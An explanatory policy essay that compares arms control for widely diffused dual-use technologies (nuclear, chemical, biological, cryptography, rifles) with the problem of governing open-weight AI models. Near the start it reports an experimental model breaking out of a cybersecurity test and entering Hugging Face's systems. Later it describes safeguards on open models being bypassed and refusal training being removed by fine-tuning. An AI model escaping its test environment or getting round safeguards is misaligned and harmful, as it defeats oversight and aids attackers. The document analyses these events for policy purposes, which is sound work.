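# Arms control precedents for governing dual-use technologies that are already widely diffused

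## What has spread: knowledge, materials, skills and copies of AI models

Arms control means agreed limits on having, making or using weapons. It is easiest when few people can make the weapon. Governments have also tried arms control and related controls on technologies whose knowledge or materials were already widespread: toxic chemicals, biology, nuclear physics, cryptography and small arms. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem in a new form. Since 2023 companies have published powerful AI models as files that anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can count or collect all the copies.

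All of these are dual-use technologies: they have civilian uses as well as uses in weapons or other serious harm. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and in 1915 the German army released it as a poison gas at Ypres. Similarly, an AI model that will analyse a cyberattack for a defender may also help an attacker build one. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public repository of AI models. According to Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

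People often use "arms control" loosely for several different things. In the strict sense, it is a limit that the holders of a weapon accept for themselves. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles that both already had. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states or groups from acquiring a weapon or the means to make it. The standard case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to get them. An export control is a national rule, which needs no treaty, that requires permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreigners. For much of the 1990s, an American company needed a licence to sell strong encryption software overseas. The difference matters for AI because an export control binds only those subject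 to one country's law, and most of the leading open-weight models come from China.

### Four kinds of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to many holders whom no single authority controls. Information can spread, such as a chemical reaction described in a textbook or a published algorithm, and so can materials, such as industrial chemicals or computer chips. Working copies can also spread, such as rifles or programs that are ready to run. Skills usually spread more slowly, because many of them are tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down.

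The table gives a rough judgement of how far each had gone when governments were trying to impose control.

| Technology | Information | Materials | Skills | Finished copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, mostly in state stockpiles |
| Biological weapons | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly | No | Partly | No, a few states only |
| Cryptography | Yes | Yes, any computer | Yes | Yes |
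| Small arms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Partly; developers withhold most training data | Partly; the largest models need costly hardware | Many can run and adapt a model, few can train one | Yes |

Nuclear weapons and open-weight models have spread in nearly opposite ways. Much of the physics of the bomb is public, but the material is scarce and only a few states have the weapon, so governments can still restrict what is needed to turn the knowledge into a bomb. Open-weight models are widely available, although few organisations could make one from scratch. Cryptography is the closest precedent, because encryption programs, like model weights, can be copied for almost nothing. Rifles have also spread as finished products, but each one takes steel and a workshop to make and has to be physically carried across borders.

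How much a copy of an AI model helps an attacker depends on the kind of attack. For a cyberattack, the model may provide most of what the attacker needs. For a chemical or biological weapon, it can provide information and perhaps some coaching, but the user still has to find the materials and do the physical work. So an arms control precedent that fails for one kind of harm may work for another, even when the model is the same.

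### How developers release a model, and why they cannot take it back

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training a leading model takes enormous resources, but the result is a set of files. Some of these sets are very large. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the flagship model of Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, in the "3T" class, meaning that it has around three trillion weights.

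The developer of a closed model keeps the files on servers it controls, so customers can send requests and receive answers but never hold the model. The developer of an open-weight model uploads the files to a public site, as Moonshot did on Hugging Face in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone can then download, copy and share them. Some models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough to run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change some of its numerical weights and therefore its behaviour. This costs very little compared with the original training.

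Open-weight models differ from open-source ones, although the press often treats the two as the same. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. Few releases meet that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the usual definition requires. Outsiders can therefore run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them.

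Nobody can recall a released model, because every download is a complete copy. If Moonshot deleted its files from Hugging Face, the downloaded copies would still work, and their owners could upload them elsewhere. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it does little to stop people who ignore it. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

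Releasing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, screen requests with separate programs, ban users, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model altogether. These measures end with release because each requires control over access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. The main safeguard left is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Because the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, anyone who holds them can train it away. It can also weaken by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed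 the change.

Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. The testers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so they have a stake in the comparison. But a joint British and American government evaluation found similar weaknesses in another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Its safeguards blocked neither the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) nor offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

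### How far open models trail closed ones

As of December 2026, the leading open-weight models include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and recent models from DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Qwen series). The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. The Chinese models are heavily used. Hall cites a Mozilla count for August in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

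*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

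Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index and found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The lag is longer on cybersecurity alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 in October, between the closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), which puts it six to seven months behind. In July, when the best open model in its tests was GLM-5.2, AISI had estimated a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months. The four-month figure came from 70 separate tasks that test particular skills, and the seven-month figure came from simulated networks in which a model has to carry an attack through many steps. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

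These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A model can be three months behind in general ability and six behind at hacking. The estimates also count time differently. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed by 3 December without a better open model. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch AI measures its cyber lag back from October, although GLM-5.3 came out in August. Counting from that release would shorten the lag by about two months.

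The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resamples its test results many times and refits the scores each time. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This threshold is generous to open models, and requiring a strictly higher best-estimate score instead would raise the average lag from four months to six.

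The choice of tests may matter more than any of this. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. A plausible reason, which Epoch AI also gives, is that open-weight developers tune their models harder to the public tests. Every estimate also excludes models that closed laboratories have built but not released. Relying on public tests and excluding unreleased models both make open models look closer than they are. Three to seven months is a fair summary of the lag between models that outsiders can test. The lag behind the best models in existence is longer, by an amount that only the laboratories know.

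The trend is also unclear. The gap AISI measures in cyber capabilities has narrowed from six to ten months, its range through most of 2025, while the gap Epoch AI measures in general capabilities has grown slightly from its 2023–2025 average of three months.

The lag matters for policy because it gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Five months after the announcement, they judged that comparable models had arrived, citing GLM-5.3. Epoch AI scores GLM-5.3 a little below Mythos Preview (160 against 165), so "comparable" may slightly overstate the match. Even so, restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead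 of only months.

### The test for a precedent

A precedent applies to model weights that are already public only if the condition it depended on also holds for them. For instance, a control that worked because some material was scarce carries over only if a harmful use of the model also requires something scarce. The fact that an older technology was dangerous and widespread, and that governments somehow managed it, is not enough.

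Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was in the news by 23 October 2026, and its weights became public on 4 November. During those twelve days Moonshot could still have delayed the release, changed the model or kept the files, but since the release it has been unable to change or withdraw the copies in circulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had already cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Unlike a refusal, this safeguard aims to leave the model with less skill to unlock. A determined user might train the skill back in, but would have to find the data and pay for the computing.

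A precedent can therefore be useless for governing GLM-5.3 but still worth following for its successor. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and already steers their developers towards safeguards and documentation beforehand.

People can make a published model more capable without changing its weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run code, open files and act without supervision. Programmers can keep improving the harness for years after the weights are released, so a model that looked safe enough to publish in August may be more capable by the following spring.

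## Why published information did not give everyone the weapon

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group has managed a mass-casualty biological attack, although much of the underlying science is public. Part of the reason is that materials are scarce, especially for nuclear weapons. Another part is that the work takes tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice rather than by reading.

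The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can express in words or symbols and can therefore store, copy and send. Most cyclists, for instance, have tacit knowledge of riding but could not write instructions that would let a beginner ride a bicycle. A skill usually passes between people who work together, and someone who has only a textbook must work out the rest by trial and error. A skill can also disappear if its holders stop practising it and teach nobody.

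### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

People often say that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. In a 1995 essay, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, he and Spinardi argued that to some extent they could. The argument runs as follows:

1. The written knowledge behind the bomb is public and will not disappear.
2. Written knowledge is not enough to design and build a working bomb. That also takes tacit knowledge, such as the judgement of experienced designers.
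3. Tacit knowledge survives only through practice and teaching. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for, say, two generations, it might die out.
4. Nobody can recover a lost skill by copying, because no complete set of instructions exists. In principle, recovering it need not be any easier than acquiring it the first time.
5. So after a long enough break, a state that wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them, even if it had all the old documents.

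Most of the evidence concerns the second premise. At Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first bombs, many physicists expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium and uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, guessed in 1942 that the theoretical work would need three experienced people and perhaps three junior ones. The first plan for the laboratory provided for fewer than fifty staff. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

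MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a recruit with the right physics background still needed five years to become useful. One had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

The spread of the bomb also suggests that detailed information was not enough to build one quickly. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had helped design the American weapon, gave Soviet scientists a detailed diagram and description of it. They set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even though it had people who had worked at Los Alamos.

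This record is weaker evidence than it looks, as MacKenzie and Spinardi partly concede. Both countries had to produce their own plutonium as well as design a bomb, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the designers also had a motive to emphasise experience, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the ban looked more dangerous if weapons depended on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists produced a credible bomb design from open sources, although they did not have to build it.

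The third and fourth premises are also too strong. Civilian nuclear power and the explosives industry keep related skills in use, so some would survive a pause in weapons work. Unlike the first designers, anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible and roughly which approaches had worked. A group might also settle for a cruder weapon than any government has wanted, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they cannot rule this out.

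Iraq tried to buy machines that could do the skilled work. It bought much of the specialised equipment it needed from Western companies and obtained relevant software, but in 1991, after about fifteen years, it still had no weapon. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 accounts for some of the delay, and a shortage of skilled people accounts for much of the rest.

"Uninvention" is too strong a word. A state that gave up nuclear weapons would not lose the ability to make them for good, but it would need time and people to get it back, and other states would have a chance to notice. MacKenzie and Spinardi aptly compare tacit knowledge to friction. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, turns the idea into a policy in which a disarming state would deliberately let its skills erode and break up the institutions and supply networks around them.

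### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, is the nearest thing to a test of what a private group can do with published science. It had plenty of money, members with scientific training and access to the open literature.

Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, first botulinum toxin and later anthrax, and its members sprayed what they had made in and around Tokyo several times. These attacks caused no known deaths. The anthrax was a vaccine strain, essentially harmless to people.

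The chemical programme did much more damage. Cult members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders 2016) puts the toll of the Tokyo attack at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. The cult had hoped to make sarin on a military scale but never managed to.

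Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, put the difference down to hands-on practice. A suitably trained chemist can follow the recipe, he argued in remarks recorded in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied the programme over several years for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes their interviews with imprisoned members, some of them on death row.

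That cannot be the whole explanation. The cult's leaders interrupted the biological work for other schemes, including a search for the Ebola virus and a laser weapon, and the scientists were short of food and sleep and regularly took LSD. Using the harmless anthrax strain was also a factual mistake, which manual skill could not have fixed but a better-informed colleague might have caught. This matters for AI because a language model can supply facts even if it can't do the laboratory work.

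Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. The need for trial and error gives less protection against people who are willing to keep trying.

### Why governments struggled too

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet biological programmes. Both governments had far more money and expertise than Aum, but in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) she found that gathering the necessary information and experts did not guarantee success. Much depended on whether a programme let its scientists work together and pass on what they learned.

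Secrecy makes tacit knowledge harder to pass on. Scientists pick it up by working alongside people who already have it, but managers of a covert programme keep teams small and separate so that nobody learns too much. Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that the conditions a programme needs to avoid detection conflict with those it needs to produce knowledge.

When the Soviet Union transferred anthrax production to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there had written procedures but still needed experienced people from the older sites and years of further work. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits this point to Kathleen Vogel, whose work on how governments assess biological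 threats centers on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice. Adalja also recalls that forecasts ignoring tacit knowledge have failed. In 2008 an American commission predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon, but no mass-casualty biological attack followed.

These studies, however, judge success by what governments wanted, which was weapons that an army could store and rely on. A terrorist group could make do with less. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make this objection in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that governments should not count on inexperience for protection. They draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience among their team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

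### Do a model's weights carry the skill?

Even if tacit knowledge cannot be stored in a computer file, a model's weights may contain some knowledge that was once considered tacit, because the line between tacit and explicit knowledge moves. Much of what experienced scientists know can be written down and is merely scattered across manuals, theses and online forums. Training gathers a good deal of it in one place.

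A model is also more useful than a paper containing the same information. A reader who gets stuck on a step that the paper left out as too obvious can ask a model about it, or upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. As an agent, the model can also plan a series of steps and run the software for them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that this would be enough. She discussed whether AI would make such weapons easier to develop in the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, and George Mason University (2024) summarises her position as being that new tools do not remove the barrier, because they demand new expertise of their own. That was in January 2024, and since then models have improved a great deal and researchers have run trials.

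### Written tests and plans

Models surpassed most specialists on written tests of expertise some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in laboratory work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the leading model, OpenAI's o3 from spring 2025, scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%.

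Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered the written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one programming task under one of these conditions. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them may overstate the novices' relative performance.

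Models working alone often did better still. This suggests the study measured how well people could pass on a model's answer more than any skill they had gained. The difference matters a lot in laboratory work, though hardly at all when answering questions on a screen.

Trials of attack planning come closer to real misuse, and their results are mixed. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between teams with and without them. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4 raised scores for plans to acquire a biological weapon 2.53-fold, but such company trials had only around eight to ten participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study at Amazon, run before a model's release. Participants with a little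 college-level science wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial in which novices planned a laboratory project with a dangerous virus, using either a pre-release version of the Beam model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was small and compared the models only with each other, so it is poor evidence about whether either one helps novices more than the internet does.

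### Hands-on trials

The largest hands-on trial found much less benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added partway through. The separate programs that block dangerous requests were switched off.

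Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. But the model group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if part of the difficulty was seeing how to do things.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

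The cause of the failures is also in dispute. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, about 21%, which looked like a lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used the right materials and method in their final attempt. The completion rate among those 29 was 41%.

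The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly and then succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even in that group, 17 of the 29 people failed.

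Better advice therefore removes part of the barrier, but current models still have trouble with the judgement that experienced scientists use to decide what to try next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and each met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it.

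Automation may get around the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments and operate the equipment. The laboratory still depends on the skill of the people who built it, prepare its chemicals and step in when machines fail, but the person requesting an experiment no longer needs that skill. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells.

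None of these trials tests the people who may matter most, those with scientific training like Aum's scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Better evidence will come slowly because such trials are expensive and ethically constrained, as *BioTIER* (2026) notes.

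The trial by Hong and colleagues used closed models and ended more than a year ago. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so by December 2026 anyone could download a model with more general ability than the ones the trial's participants used. In an informal comparison, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded answers to one laboratory question. The open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their best, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question is not enough to rank the models, but the result suggests that people can now get expert-level answers from models whose safeguards they can remove.

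### If the barrier holds, and if it falls

The trials suggest that models have made choosing, planning and troubleshooting easier, but have helped much less with manual work. If manual work remains a barrier, an open-weight model mostly adds to information that was already public, and governments can still monitor the materials, equipment and trained people that an attacker needs.

The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectors since it took effect in 1975, and journals have published research on dangerous pathogens throughout that time, yet biological attacks have been rare, probably in part because the weapons are hard to make. If that barrier falls, some older precedents will look less successful. A treaty or publication policy that seemed adequate while few people could use the information might fail once many can.

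The uninvention argument would also be weaker. It relies on skills dying out when people stop practising them, but a skill that a model can teach does not die out that way. If the model's weights are public, people can keep copies indefinitely.

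## Why some dual-use technologies can be verified and others cannot

When a weapon is no longer hard to make, states can still agree not to make it, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this a puzzle. Military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016, and two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less if both armed less. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, doesn't explain why states refuse inspections that would let them prove their compliance.

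Coe and Vaynman's answer is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. A thorough search would have covered Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, at a time when the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

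Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches it. A deal deters secret cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the value of cheating, which is the advantage G that new weapons would bring times the chance λ that the attempt succeeds in a given period, minus the cost k. On the left, S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most the deal can offer as a reward. A state that cheats loses that reward if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and monitoring catches it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts payoffs that come a period later.

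The more tempting the weapon, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. But inspections also give a state's rival information that would help in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point the rival would do better to exploit that information than to keep the deal. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon.

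### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it has four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy armour and large guns, and a cargo ship does not.
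- **Development pathway.** If the same equipment and methods produce both versions, a state can work on the weapon while claiming to work on the civilian product.
- **Deployment patterns.** By the 1970s the superpowers kept many long-range missiles in underground silos, but launched their space rockets from well-known sites above ground.
- **Speed of conversion.** The faster a state can turn a civilian product into a weapon, the less time others have to notice.

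Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, which is the range and depth of those uses, and marginal cost, which is the cost of making and fielding one more unit. Cheap technologies tend to spread into more uses.

When distinguishability is low, other states need closer monitoring to detect a violation. High integration means that each inspection also discloses more information unrelated to the treaty. For example, inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, and perhaps how its best commercial power systems work.

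Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons in the industrial era. Some technologies changed character over time, so the study divides the 24 into 29 episodes. The table shows the prediction for each combination and the episodes in it.

| | Niche | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. 2 episodes: long-range rockets after 1970, space technology before 1970 | Disclosure problem. States can agree, but rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and modern rifles |
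| **Hard to distinguish** | Detection problem. States can make narrow agreements with intrusive inspections. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | Both problems, which make agreement nearly impossible (the "dead zone"). 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones after 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology after 1953, space technology after 1970 |

Only one new arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, covers a technology in the "dead zone", where civilian use is widespread and military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. That treaty has no inspectors. Drones show how a technology can move into the dead zone over time. Early military drones did not resemble anything in civilian use, and in 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of the larger ones. In 2006 the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and cheap civilian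 models multiplied. By 2012 the export limits covered only 7% of drone systems.

### The anti-satellite talks

The superpowers' attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons are a good test because the technology changed category while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. The United States therefore accepted the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit without any provision for inspections.

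During the 1970s both countries built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Satellites also took on many more jobs, from supporting conventional forces to helping commercial shipping, so inspecting them would have revealed far more than before.

In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that it cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused because they regarded the shuttle as civilian, but they struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. They in turn suspected that Soviet satellites concealed weapons. The talks stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and further efforts in the early and late 1980s also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify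 a complete ban, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that inspections might compromise secret American systems and harm civilian uses of space.

Bad relations between the United States and the Soviet Union cannot fully explain their failure to limit anti-satellite weapons, because they signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles, in June 1979 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. The Reagan administration's concerns about verification may have been partly an excuse to avoid a limit it did not want, since it successfully tested its own anti-satellite weapon in 1985. The Carter administration's internal records are better evidence that verification was difficult, because they describe the same problem at a time when the United States was seeking a ban.

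### Reactors, rifles and chemical plants

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is niche. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so other states need inspectors to find out which. Inspecting nuclear plants reveals little else, because they are separate from most military and economic activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets. According to Vaynman and Volpe, they raised no wider military concerns and saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

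Rifles made since 1840 get the opposite scores. Vaynman and Volpe rate them as easy to distinguish, because most later improvements, such as rapid fire, suited armies far more than hunters. Armies also use rifles everywhere. As the theory predicts, agreements on rifles include no inspections, except those that victors have imposed on defeated countries. The theory covers only what states can agree on and check, so it does not predict that an agreement will keep rifles away from anyone else.

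Chemical technology is harder to place because it has the same scores as biotechnology. Its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and although chemical weapons belong to a few specialised military units, the civilian industry supplies almost every part of the economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe group chemicals with nuclear technology but put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. They argue that chemical companies accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention because they were used to government inspectors and by the 1990s had few secrets worth stealing, while biotechnology companies opposed inspections because they had new discoveries to protect.

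This account of the two industries is plausible, but it draws on the history of the negotiations, which the theory is supposed to explain. The scores alone would have predicted the same result for both. The result seems to have depended on how many valuable secrets an industry had, which is related to how widely people use its products but is not the same thing.

### Where open-weight models fall

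Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve or support other weapons, such as electricity. They also left out cryptology, the closest precedent for model weights. Scoring an open-weight model therefore takes their theory beyond its intended scope. They do include cyber weapons, however, and a model set up to break into networks is close to one.

| Attribute | Open-weight models | Result |
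|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | A set of files. Tests can show what a model is able to do, but not what its holder intends to do with it | Hard to distinguish |
| Development pathway | Military and civilian developers use the same chips and training methods, and either can start from a published model | Hard to distinguish |
| Deployment patterns | The model runs on ordinary servers, and a defender and an attacker may ask it to analyse the same code | Hard to distinguish |
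| Speed of conversion | Fine-tuning is quick and cheap, and some harmful uses need only a different request | Hard to distinguish |
| Pervasiveness | Companies, researchers and governments use the same models for many kinds of work | Widely used |
| Marginal cost | Another copy costs almost nothing, though running the largest models takes expensive hardware | Widely used |

Every attribute places the technology in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe reach the same conclusion about AI in general. They expect that inspectors could tell military systems from civilian ones only by examining their inner workings, and that states would refuse this access because similar AI will be used in their other weapons and commercial products. They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. In 2015, for example, the United States and China made an agreement meant to reduce industrial espionage by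 hackers, without limiting the tools that hackers use. Under such agreements, however, other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

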